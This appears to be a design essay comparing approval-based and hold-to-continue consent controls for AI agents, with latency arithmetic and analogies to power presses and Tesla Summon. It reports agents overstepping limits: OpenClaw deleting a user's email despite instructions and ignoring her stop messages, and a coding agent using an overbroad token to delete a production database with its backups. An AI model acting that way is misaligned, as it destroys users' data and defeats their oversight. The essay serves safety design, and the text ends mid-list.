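# Hold-to-continue and approve-then-execute: two ways for people to consent to what an AI agent does

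## The two designs and what each does when the person is silent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, for example to search the web, edit files, send messages or pay bills. People who use agents need a way to consent to what the agents do, and there are two basic designs for this. Under approve-then-execute, a single approval beforehand lets the agent carry out an action or a whole plan to the end. Under hold-to-continue, the agent may act only while the person keeps signaling assent, such as by holding down a key or answering a check every few minutes, and it stops when the signals stop.

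Most of the time, an agent working under an approval and an agent working under a held key do the same things at the same speed. They behave differently when the person goes silent, which can happen because the phone rings, the laptop loses its connection, or the person has begun to have doubts and has not yet decided what to do about them.

### From a tool call to an effect

The model acts on files and mailboxes only through the program around it, called the harness. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) uses this word for the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle. The model reads the user's request and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to do one thing, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the text so far and runs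 the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call.

Every tool call goes through the harness, which can pause or refuse it, so a person's consent can have some effect there. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes a kit for building agents that checks each call in several steps. A matching deny rule blocks the call. If no deny rule matches, the session's permission mode may allow it, and if the mode doesn't settle it, a stored allow rule may. Only a call that none of these settles reaches the function that can ask a person. One mode skips that function and refuses any unsettled call, which suits scripts that run with nobody there to answer.

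Some calls can still be undone after the harness passes them on. The commit point is the last moment at which someone can still withhold an action's effect, and where it falls depends on the tool. Google's *Method*, the reference page for Gmail's delete call, describes the deletion as immediate and permanent, and advises developers to prefer the call that moves a message to the trash. Muhammad's *Gmail API batchDelete* puts the recovery window for trashed mail at 30 days, whereas one batch deletion can erase 1,000 messages without moving any of them to the trash. The delete call's commit point therefore comes when the harness sends the request, while the trash call's comes about a month after the message leaves the inbox.

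### One mailbox under both designs

Suppose a woman wants an agent to clear old newsletters out of her mailbox. The agent finds 600 of them, and the harness moves them to the trash in batches of 20, one batch every five seconds, so the job takes two and a half minutes.

Under approve-then-execute, the harness shows her the list and waits. If she goes to lunch without answering, nothing happens to the mailbox. If she clicks yes and then goes to lunch, all 600 messages are in the trash when she gets back. Suppose instead that she stays, and a minute after clicking yes, with 240 messages already in the trash, she remembers that one of the senders also mails her tax receipts. The agent keeps moving 20 messages to the trash every five seconds until she finds a way to stop it and uses it.

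Under hold-to-continue, she holds a key down while the agent works. When she has doubts, she lets go, and the harness withholds the thirteenth batch, leaving 240 messages in the trash and 360 in the inbox. The same thing happens if she faints, or if she lets go to reach for the phone, though in that case she didn't want to stop and will have to start the job again.

A lease gives a slightly different result. It is a permission that lapses at a set time, or after a set amount of use, unless someone renews it. If each renewal covered 100 messages and she walked off at message 240, the agent would stop after message 300.

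Under both designs, the agent does not start until the person says yes. If the person then goes silent, the agent continues under approve-then-execute and stops under hold-to-continue. The typical mistake under approve-then-execute is therefore to continue after the person has stopped consenting, while under hold-to-continue it is to stop when the person still consents. How much harm a mistaken stop does depends on whether the task has a safe state nearby, meaning a condition in which it can be left unfinished without further harm. A half-cleared inbox is a safe state. A half-finished move between two mail accounts is not, because some originals are gone and their copies have not yet been made.

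Holding a key, however, does not make anyone look at the list, which the approval step at least showed her. And if the agent had deleted all 600 messages in a single batch, releasing the key a minute later would have achieved nothing, because hold-to-continue helps only when the commit points are spread out over the work.

### The family of controls

Both designs come in several forms, which differ in the assent signal, that is, in whatever the system reads as a person's yes.

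| Control | Assent signal | The person does nothing more, or leaves | The person has a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve-then-execute** | | | |
| Approval of each action | A yes to one tool call | That call runs to its end; the next one waits | She refuses the next call; a call already running needs a separate stop |
| Approval of a whole plan | One yes to a list of steps | Every step runs | She needs a separate stop |
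| Standing rule | A stored yes to a kind of action | Every matching call runs, with no new question | She has to find the rule and remove it |
| **Hold-to-continue** | | | |
| Holding a control | Steady pressure on a key or button | The agent stops on release | She lets go |
| Answering periodic checks | A response to each check | The agent stops when the time for answering runs out | She answers no, or does not answer |
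| Renewing a lease | A renewal before the permission lapses | The agent stops when the lease runs out | She lets it lapse, or ends it early if the system allows that |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has all the forms of approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan, and allow rules approve particular tools in advance. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

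Hold-to-continue takes much of its vocabulary from machinery. A hold-to-run control keeps a machine moving only while someone holds it. A vigilance device, called an alerter in North America, requires a train driver to respond at intervals and stops the train if the driver does not. The renewal interval is the time, or the number of actions, that the system allows between one assent signal and the next. For a held key, it is close to zero. Interrupt latency is the time between the event that should trigger a stop and the moment effects cease. After the last signal, an agent under hold-to-continue can go on for at most one renewal interval plus the interrupt latency.

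The two halves of the table are less distinct than they look. If the person goes silent, an agent that needs approval for each tiny action halts almost as promptly as one under a held key, because its next call waits for an approval. A lease that runs for a year is effectively a standing rule. The designs are still worth separating because they differ in who sets the limit on what the agent can do with one consent. Under an approval, the limit is the size of the proposal, which the model usually writes, while under a lease it is a number chosen by whoever configures the harness.

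### Stop buttons and veto windows

Both designs can include a stop button, but neither is equivalent to one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists interruptibility among its principles, which means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It advises developers to build those means outside the agent's reasoning loop. That is sound advice, but an agent with only a stop button continues unless someone presses it, whether the person is content, asleep or away, so the person's silence does not show consent.

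A harness can keep approval separate from pausing and stopping. In *enclawed* (2026), a hardening framework for personal AI assistants, an action of a type that requires approval waits in a queue until a human allows or denies it, but the operator can pause or stop the agent at any time. If the operator stops the agent while an action is waiting, that action no longer needs a decision.

A veto window is easy to mistake for an approval. The agent announces what it is about to do and proceeds unless someone objects within, say, ten minutes. Both can show a question, a wait and a button for no, but they differ in what happens when the countdown ends. If the harness drops the action, this is an approval with a time limit. If the harness carries it out, silence has counted as consent, even if nobody was there to see the question. That may be sensible for minor, reversible actions where delay does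 more harm than error, but it does not establish that anyone agreed.

In February 2026, a safeguard that only looked like an approval requirement failed in a real mailbox. Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens a long conversation to make room for more, and her instruction was lost. The agent began trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she sent four messages, from asking what was going on to "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed the processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw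 wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to an AI-written summary in the incident record, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

Yue had good reason to think she was using approve-then-execute. But the approval requirement was only a sentence in the model's input, and apparently nothing in the harness would block a deletion once that sentence was gone. Her attempts to stop the agent were also just text in the chat. If the harness had enforced the requirement, it would have blocked any deletion she hadn't approved, no matter how much of the conversation the model had lost.

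### Where the continuing designs came from

Hold-to-continue is more than a century old. A steam locomotive carried a fireman as well as a driver, and the fireman could nearly always stop the train if something happened to the driver. Electric trains needed no fireman, so the driver worked alone in the cab, as How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?* explains. When New York's subway opened in 1904, its trains had a controller that cut the power and applied the brakes if the motorman took his hand away. The device later spread through trams with a crew of one, especially the mass-produced Birney Safety Car.

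The "dead man" on the London tube was a sprung knob on the starting lever that stopped the train when the driver released it. According to a description from *The Times*, reprinted in the Lyttelton Times (1920), a driver busy with gradients, curves and signals was apt to forget the knob and let go by accident. The train then stopped with a rush of air and a jerk that threw everyone out of their seats, and it could not start again until the pumps had restored the air pressure. More than one volunteer driver did this during a railway strike. The railways could tolerate these accidental stops because a stationary train is usually safe, unlike a moving train with nobody in charge. For an AI agent, the risks of stopping and continuing have to be compared separately for each task.

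The phrase "dead man's switch" can mislead because it also covers devices that start an action, rather than stop one, when the person is silent. For example, some programs send a stored message or erase data when their owner has not logged in for a week.

### How present agents ask for permission

Nearly all the designs now in use rely on approval. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents, then tested five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder, assigned tasks under each available setting, and then revoked the permission to see whether that worked.

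Only three of the 21 proposals have the user decide while the agent runs, and two of those save the answer as a rule for later requests. By contrast, four of the five commercial agents asked the user for decisions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

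Users also could not rely on the labels. With Claude's setting for drafts at "Needs approval", the chatbot created an email draft without asking, and its log marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. Creating a draft is a minor action, but a user who had chosen that setting would have assumed that Claude was taking no action, since it had not asked for approval.

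Only six of the 21 proposals they reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. A new session started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again when the user reopened that session. A lease would have prevented this because the permission would have expired. Their taxonomy has no category for consent that the user must keep giving. The closest commercial equivalent is probably OpenAI's watch mode, which pauses a browsing agent on certain sites when the user stops watching.

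Since those tests, the most common default has moved further from requiring a person's approval. Anthropic said in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that it introduced the mode partly because users could not start a large task and walk away while every file write and command needed approval. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model allows or blocks actions in the person's place, so the agent keeps working if the user leaves. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans.

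## Working out whether a stop can arrive in time

Before choosing between an approval and a hold, a designer needs to know what a stop would achieve for each action the agent can take. Letting go of a key prevents only what the agent has not yet done. If the agent is partway through sending 2,000 separate messages, that may be most of them, but if it has just sent a bank transfer, there is nothing left to stop.

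### Sorting the actions

The designer can start by separating the agent's actions that take effect gradually and can be stopped halfway from those that take effect at once. A hold can limit the damage from a long run of messages, but a single transfer needs a person's consent beforehand or a way to undo it afterward.

Whether a stop can arrive in time depends on how many commit points the work has and how much time lies between them. The work's duration is a poor guide. A transfer may take a day to reach the other bank and still be impossible to recall from the first second, because its commit point came at the start. A two-second job made up of forty small file edits can stop after the tenth.

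Whether a stop can arrive in time depends more on the tool than on the task. An agent can trash 600 newsletters in thirty batches, with chances to stop it between them, or in a single call. So the designer has to sort tool calls by whether a stop can arrive in time, which is hard for some tools. With a command line, for example, an agent can list a folder in one command and erase a disk in the next. Unless the harness can distinguish those two commands, it is safest to treat every command as taking effect at once.

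Some actions, such as moving mail from one account to another, take time but must not stop in the middle. If the person releases the hold during one of these, the agent can stop only at the next safe state, and the time it needs to get there is part of the delay.

### Two buttons on a power press

Factory engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A mechanical power press drives one half of a die onto the other hard enough to cut or shape sheet metal, often within reach of the operator's hands. The force comes from a flywheel, which a clutch connects to the crankshaft. Once a full-revolution clutch engages, the crankshaft makes a full turn and nobody can interrupt the stroke. A part-revolution clutch can disengage at any point, and a brake then stops the slide that carries the upper half of the die.

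*Mechanical power presses* (29 CFR 1910.217), the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule for these machines, covers two controls that look almost the same, since both have a pair of buttons that the operator must press with both hands. With a two-hand trip, pressing the buttons starts the stroke, and the buttons have no effect on it afterward. With a two-hand control, the employer must be able to set the press so that it needs pressure from both hands the whole time the die is closing. Where several people work one press with such controls, the slide has to stop if any of them takes a hand off a button. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide for employers, likewise explains that the trip only activates the stroke, whereas the control "requires continued pressure".

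The trip corresponds to approve-then-execute for agents, and the two-hand control corresponds to hold-to-continue. Engineers choose between them based on the press's clutch, not on how much they trust the operator. J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, lists the trip as a safeguard for full-revolution presses and the two-hand control for part-revolution ones. A full-revolution press finishes its stroke once it starts, so making someone keep holding down two buttons would be pointless.

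Both controls protect the operator by distance. The buttons have to be so far from the die that a hand leaving them can't get there while the die is still dangerous. The rule assumes that a hand moves at 63 inches per second, about 1.6 meters per second. For the two-hand control, the minimum distance in inches is

Ds = 63 × Ts

where Ts is the time in seconds that the press needs to stop. The employer measures it with the crankshaft at about 90 degrees, roughly where the slide moves fastest. If the press stops in 0.2 seconds, the buttons must be more than 12.6 inches from the die.

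The formula for the trip has the same shape:

Dm = 63 × Tm

but Tm is the longest time the press can take to close the die after the operator trips it. The stroke can't be called off, so the hand has to stay away until the stroke is over. On a full-revolution press the clutch can engage only at certain points of the turn. If there is one such point and the operator presses the buttons just after it has gone by, the press waits almost a full revolution before the clutch catches, and then needs another half revolution to bring the die down. Tm is therefore the time for one and a half revolutions. With more engaging points the wait is shorter, and the rule gives

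Tm = (½ + 1 ÷ number of engaging points) × time for one revolution.

If a press turns once a second and has one engaging point, Tm is 1.5 seconds and the buttons must be more than 94.5 inches away, nearly eight feet. With fourteen engaging points, Tm falls to 0.57 seconds and the distance to 36 inches. The one-point press, which nobody can stop, needs seven and a half times the distance of a press that stops in 0.2 seconds.

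Neither formula includes time for the operator to notice a danger or decide how to respond. Leaving that time out is justified for a press with a two-hand control, because the operator has to take a hand off a button to reach the die, and doing so stops the press.

An agent's user gets that protection only when she leaves. If she walks away, her hand comes off the key and the agent stops without anyone having to judge what it was doing. But if the agent starts doing something wrong while she is holding the key, she won't let go until she notices the error. For a user who is present, the press formula leaves out the time she takes to notice, which may well be the largest term.

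The press rule also requires employers to fit a brake monitor on some presses. The monitor measures the braking on every stroke and blocks the next stroke if the press has become too slow to stop in time, given how far away the buttons are. A harness could do the same for an agent by timing how long effects continue after each release and refusing to start a new run if that time exceeds what the designer allowed for.

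### The general formula, and three ways of stopping

Outside power presses, the usual reference for such distances is an international standard, ISO 13855. Its current edition is the third, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which replaced the edition of 2010. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, gives the main formula as

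S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the distance in millimeters between the safeguard and the danger. K is the speed at which a person approaches, 2,000 millimeters per second for a hand or arm and 1,600 for someone walking. T is the overall response time. DDS is an allowance for how far someone can reach past the protective device before it responds, and Z covers things like measurement error and brakes that lose force.

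Most of the work is in finding T, which is the sum of the safety devices' response time, the time the machine takes to stop, and a tolerance. If these are 0.03, 0.15 and 0.02 seconds, T is 0.2 seconds and K × T is 400 millimeters before the allowances are added. For the same T, the US press rule requires 320 millimeters because it assumes a lower hand speed.

An engineer who measures T instead of calculating it takes the highest of ten readings. Using the highest is better than using the average, but ten readings would be too few for an agent, because network delays are mostly short and occasionally very long. If one release in a hundred is delayed by ten seconds, ten trials have about a 90% chance of missing it.

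The 2024 edition also covers moving hazards, such as mobile robots. When the person's direction of approach is unknown, the formula adds the distance the machine travels after the safeguard detects someone. This distance is the machine's starting speed multiplied by T, adjusted for braking and for any acceleration before the controls respond. The equivalent calculation for an agent is simpler because an agent has no momentum. It keeps taking a certain number of actions per second until the stop takes effect.

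How the machine stops matters as well as when. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets out for the company's robot arms:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately. JVL, a maker of motors, calls this an uncontrolled stop in its manual.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then cuts the power.
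- Category 2 brings it to rest in a controlled way and leaves the power on.

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are acceptable for shutting down when there is danger, while category 2 is only for changing the operating mode.

All three stop categories have rough equivalents for agents. Killing the harness's process, or revoking the passwords and keys it uses, resembles category 0. It is quick, but it may leave a step unfinished, such as a file half written. In a category 1 stop, the harness would refuse new tool calls, let the current step finish or undo it, and then revoke the agent's access. Pausing the agent with its session open and its access intact corresponds to category 2. That suits a user who has to answer the door, but it is a poor response to an agent that may be malfunctioning, because only the pause prevents the next tool call.

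A released key doesn't show which of these the person wants, since she may have sneezed or seen something alarming. The harness could cover both cases by treating every release as a controlled stop and withdrawing the agent's access if she doesn't resume within a short time, but this would occasionally mean starting afresh. Even a category 0 stop has no effect on a request that a remote service has already accepted.

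### A time budget for an agent

When a person stops the agent, a designer can estimate the interrupt latency the way engineers estimate T, by adding up the times of steps that happen one after another.

The person has to notice that something is wrong, which depends on what the screen shows and how fast it scrolls. Then she has to decide that it is worth stopping for and use the control, which takes a fraction of a second if her finger is already on it and several minutes if it is in another building. Finally, the signal has to travel from her device to the harness.

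The next delay, which designers easily overlook, is the time until the harness checks the control. A harness may check only between tool calls, or only every few seconds, so a signal that arrives just after one check isn't read until the next. A press has the same kind of delay while it reaches an engaging point, but that delay comes before starting rather than stopping. If a single tool call runs for two minutes and the harness can't interrupt it, the delay can be two minutes.

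Finally, some calls will already be in flight when the harness stops issuing new ones. A number is more useful for these than a time, because what matters is how many there are and whether anyone can recall them. So the overrun, the number of actions that still take effect after the event that calls for a stop, is

overrun = (actions per second × latency) + calls in flight.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose an agent is sending invitations to 2,000 people, two a second. The harness passes them on in batches of ten and checks between batches, every five seconds, whether the user is still holding the key. The agent then starts attaching the wrong file. The user takes 4 seconds to notice and 1 second to decide and let go. The signal takes half a second to reach the harness, which may not check for another 5 seconds. Stopping the agent can therefore take up to 10.5 seconds, enough time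 for 21 messages to go out with the wrong file.

The example assumes that the mail service sends each message as it receives it, so no messages are waiting to be sent. If the service instead kept a queue of 500 messages, letting go of the key would stop the harness, but the service would still send the queued messages.

The budget shows which improvements are worth making. If the harness checks the key before every message, the longest wait falls from 5 seconds to half a second, the total to 6 seconds and the overrun to 12 messages. Making the network instantaneous would reduce the overrun by only one more message. Almost all the remaining delay is the user's own 5 seconds, during which 10 messages go out at two a second, however good the engineering is.

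Changing the agent's pace or its commit points helps far more. If the agent sends one message every 5 seconds, two or three messages go out during a latency of 10.5 seconds. Alternatively, the harness could hold each message in an outbox for 15 seconds and freeze the outbox when the person releases the key. The stop would take effect 10.5 seconds after the first bad message entered the outbox, so none of the bad messages would go out. Every good message would go out 15 seconds late, which hardly matters for invitations.

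### What the hold itself saves

To show that a held key is better than an ordinary approval with a stop button beside it, we still have to compare the two controls in the same situation. Suppose a user with a stop button takes 2 seconds longer to stop the agent than a user with a held key, because she has to find the button and click it. Everything else stays as in the illustrative example. For the user who leaves, we count the time from when she goes.

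| | Watching, holds a key | Watching, has a stop button | Leaves, key comes up | Leaves, nobody presses stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 4 s | 4 s | Not needed | Does not happen |
| Deciding and acting | 1 s | 3 s | Not needed | Does not happen |
| Transmission | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | None |
| Waiting for the harness to look | Up to 5 s | Up to 5 s | Up to 5 s | None |
| Longest overrun | 10.5 s, 21 messages | 12.5 s, 25 messages | 5.5 s, 11 messages | The rest of the list |

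If the user is watching and notices the wrong attachment in 4 seconds, holding a key prevents 4 of the 25 bad messages that would go out with a stop button. If she takes a minute to notice, the hold prevents a smaller share, because 133 bad messages go out instead of 137. If she leaves early in the run, 11 more messages go out with a held key, compared with nearly 2,000 with a stop button.

The main argument for a hold is therefore that it stops the agent when the person is absent. The argument would be stronger if holding a key also made people notice errors sooner, but whether it does is a question about attention that can't be settled by arithmetic.

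The budget also helps to locate what went wrong in a failed stop. When Summer Yue tried to stop the agent that was trashing her inbox, the main problem was apparently that nothing in the harness treated her messages as a stop, so the wait for the harness to check for one had no upper limit. The human parts of the budget mattered less, because she was present and alarmed but had no working remote control. Either a held key on her phone or a plain stop button would have ended the run much sooner, provided that the harness obeyed it.

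### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into an obstacle, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held both the production database and its backups. "It took 9 seconds," wrote the founder, Jer Crane, in a post that the AI Incident Database quotes.

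The deletion was a single API call, that is, one request to Railway's servers. Releasing the key after the request was sent would not have saved any of the data, just as releasing the control on a press with a full-revolution clutch doesn't stop the stroke. To prevent the deletion, a user would have had to recognize the command as a mistake and let go before the harness passed it on. A slightly quicker user or a better control might therefore not have been enough, even though nine seconds is only a little less than the 10.5 in the illustrative budget.

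According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for everything in the account, and used it to call the deletion function directly. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API ran immediately and could not be undone. A customer who had lost a volume through the same function on 13 April was told, in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

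So the same action had two commit points, 48 hours apart, depending on whether the agent used the API or the dashboard. In a copy of his post on Readwise, Crane writes that he had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That was far too late for the API, but with the dashboard he would have had more than 47 hours left.

Railway eventually recovered the data, and it now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however the request is made. Abdelwahab sums up the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". For actions that would otherwise take effect at once, this looks like better protection than any control the user could hold, because it requires someone to notice within two days rather than react quickly. Over a weekend, though, people might not notice in time. This deletion happened on a Friday, and a 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday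 afternoon ends on Sunday.

An approval before the call would at least have come at the right moment, but it might not have worked. The command that Abdelwahab reproduces identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that it belonged to production. Crane complained that Railway's API had asked for no confirmation, but a busy person who believed the agent was working in staging might have said yes to a confirmation that showed only that string.

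### A car on a held button

Tesla's Summon gives a larger body of evidence about a hold that works remotely. The owner stands outside the car and presses a button in a phone app. In the version called Actually Smart Summon, the car drives itself through a parking lot to the owner or to a chosen spot, moving only while the owner keeps pressing.

Tesla's *Summon*, a page in the Chinese edition of the Model 3 manual, covers both an absent owner and one who is present and sees a problem. If the owner is absent, the session ends when the phone goes to sleep or loses its connection, when the car has traveled 475 meters, or when it has been moving for seven and a half minutes. The car pauses when it is more than 100 meters from the phone, and the session ends at 105 meters. For an owner who sees a problem, Tesla warns that there may be a "slight delay" between releasing the button and the car stopping,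 depending on connection quality, and tells owners to anticipate obstacles.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry on 6 January 2025 covering an estimated 2,585,000 cars. Its opening document, *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025), reported several allegations of crashes in which the user had "too little reaction time" to avoid the crash, either by watching the car or by releasing the button. The agency also planned to examine whether delays in the app's connection lengthened the stopping distance.

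Ten days later, the investigators sent Tesla NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025). For each crash, they asked when the user had released the button relative to the impact, how long before the crash the last alert had appeared, and how fast the car was going. They also asked what limits Tesla had set on latency and lost connections, and what it had assumed about reaction time. Anyone who builds a hold-to-continue control for an agent could record the same information, using the agent's first unwanted effect in place of the impact.

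Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the agency closed the inquiry on 3 April 2026. It had counted 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, with no injuries. According to NHTSA's closing document, *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), owners had run millions of Summon sessions, and almost all the incidents caused only minor damage. The cars mostly hit parking gates, short bollards and vehicles parked next to them.

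Most of these collisions happened early in a session, for instance while the car was backing out close to an obstacle. The app did not give users a complete view around the car, so they often couldn't tell that an impact was coming. Even at one meter per second, a car covers a half-meter gap in half a second, which is too little time for anyone to notice, decide and let go. The hold was working, but stopping the car took longer than the time available.

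In three of the crashes the agency describes, the user gave no command to stop, which with this control presumably means that the user kept pressing the button. Two happened in snow, when the cars' forward cameras were partly or fully covered. The app's video showed that the cameras were covered, but the cars kept going and hit parked vehicles. In the third, a car failed to yield to the arm of a garage gate. In all three, the pressed button counted as consent even though the user had not noticed the problem or had not acted on it.

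Tesla released six software updates during the inquiry. According to the agency, they improved the car's ability to detect a blocked camera, a gate or another object. Its descriptions of the updates don't include a faster response to the button. When a person can't notice a hazard and react in the time available, the machine has to detect the hazard itself.

The held button may still have been useful. When a user saw trouble and let go in time, there was no crash and probably no report, so the agency's count consists largely of cases in which the hold did not help. The count also doesn't show how often a session ended harmlessly because a phone lost its connection or its owner looked away and let go. The inquiry is good evidence that a hold does little for someone who notices trouble late, but it contains almost no evidence about what happens when the user is absent, which is when a hold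 should help most.

Some reports also overstate what the agency concluded when it closed the inquiry. Electrek's *Tesla increases Actually Smart Summon speed by 33% in new FSD update* (2026) states that the agency had found Tesla's fixes adequate. The agency said it closed the inquiry because incidents were rare and minor, and added that the closing was not a finding that no defect exists.

Electrek reported in May 2026 that Tesla had raised Summon's top speed from 6 to 8 miles per hour on cars with its newer computer. A car covers 2.7 meters per second at 6 miles per hour and 3.6 at 8. If an owner needs one second to react and the connection adds half a second, the car now travels 5.4 meters before it begins to brake, a third farther than the 4 meters it traveled before. Tesla says the new software reacts faster, which should help when the car detects the obstacle itself, but the delay is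 unchanged when the owner has to stop the car.

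## Building an approval that covers exactly what is executed

When an action can't be stopped once it starts, such as a bank transfer, the protection has to come from approval beforehand. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay a printer's invoice of $1,840. The harness shows her a request, she clicks yes, and four minutes later, after other work, the agent sends the payment. Her approval covers what the agent did only if the request showed her what the payment would do and the agent made that payment, once, while the facts she relied on still held.

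### Showing the effect

The payment reaches the bank as a tool call with an account number, an amount and perhaps a dozen other fields. Few people can judge a request in that form, so a harness may show a description the model wrote. The bookkeeper then approves the description, but the harness carries out the call.

In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built a gateway between the agent and its tools that generates the approval card from the call itself. Anything the agent adds goes in a box marked untrusted. In one test, the agent's description of an email left out a blind-copied recipient. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted the email when they saw only the description, and all refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients. Across the tests, the card raised the share of bad requests that the models caught from 30%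 to 98%. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests that resembled bad ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No people took part, so the result shows how much the missing information mattered, but not how often a busy person would read the card.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that work in a web browser, where a button's label may not accurately describe what the button does. The card takes the recipient, the amount and the destination site from the form the browser is about to submit. It appears in the browser's own frame, outside the web page, and the default answer is no.

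Even a card built from the call can fail to show the effect. A faithful copy of the call that deleted PocketOS's database would have shown the user little more than a string of letters and digits. The harness needs to look up the string and show that it refers to the production database, that the backups are on the same volume, and that nobody can undo the deletion. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up cloud servers, similarly checks its record of what already exists, lists the changes it would make, and totals them in a line such as "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". A user who expected a small edit knows to stop if they see that Terraform would destroy three servers.

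### Tying the yes to one action

Banks already have to tie a payer's consent to a particular payment. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the European Commission's technical standards for payments, requires them to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to make the authentication code specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code, and the bank may accept the code only once. For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and to the payees. The rule doesn't cover how the total is divided among the payees, so a harness that follows this model should also tie the approval to each amount.

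Most agent actions have more fields than an amount and a payee. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway covers all of them with a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data does. The gateway first rewrites the call in a standard form, so that identical calls always produce the same fingerprint. It stores that version and builds the card from it. If the user approves, her phone signs the fingerprint and the gateway executes the stored call, so the agent can't substitute another. The phone may be unnecessary, since a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer did about as well in their experiments.

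A fingerprint of the call covers a file's name but not its contents. If the bookkeeper approves sending report.pdf and the agent then regenerates the file, the fingerprint still matches. The harness can fingerprint the contents as well, or set aside a copy when it asks for approval and send that copy.

Making the approval single-use prevents a common accident, the duplicate payment. If the connection drops just after the bank accepts the payment, the agent may receive an error and try again. If the harness has already used up the approval, the second attempt needs a new one, and the bookkeeper can check whether the first went through. An expiry time limits how old her decision can be when the agent acts on it. A few minutes may be enough for a payment she is waiting to see, while an approval left unused since Friday probably shouldn't release money on Monday. Stored approvals can also be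 misused after their context has changed, a problem that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Always-On Agents* for agents that keep permissions between sessions.

### Seventeen approvals that did not fit

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories about approval defects, all since fixed, in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the product executed, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. For example, an approval for a file transfer on one machine also allowed the transfer on another, and an approval prompt left out some of a command's arguments. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a fact it depended on had changed. In one, the operator's policy became stricter while an approved action was queued, and the action still ran.

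The 12 cases show that better binding and display would help even if the agent acted as soon as the person said yes. The split between 12 and 5 may not hold elsewhere, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and the collection doesn't measure how often such failures happen. Most fixes added a check of one fact, usually at execution.

### Checking again at the commit point

Terraform makes a simple check of this kind when a user applies a saved plan. According to a reply on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the saved plan includes the serial number of the record Terraform based it on, and that number increases with every new version of the record. Before applying the plan, Terraform compares the saved number with the latest one and refuses to continue if they differ. The check covers only Terraform's own record, so it misses changes that someone makes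 directly at the cloud provider.

A single number isn't enough when an approval depends on several facts kept by different services. Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, under which a service carries out an action only if it has a complete and current justification at the commit point. A justification has five parts, illustrated here with the printer's invoice:

- **Grant:** the bookkeeper's yes is still in force and names this exact payment.
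- **Premises:** the facts she relied on still hold, such as the version of the invoice she saw.
- **Dependencies:** anything that had to happen first has happened, such as a colleague confirming the delivery.
- **Binding:** the payment about to go out matches the approved one in payee, amount and every other field.
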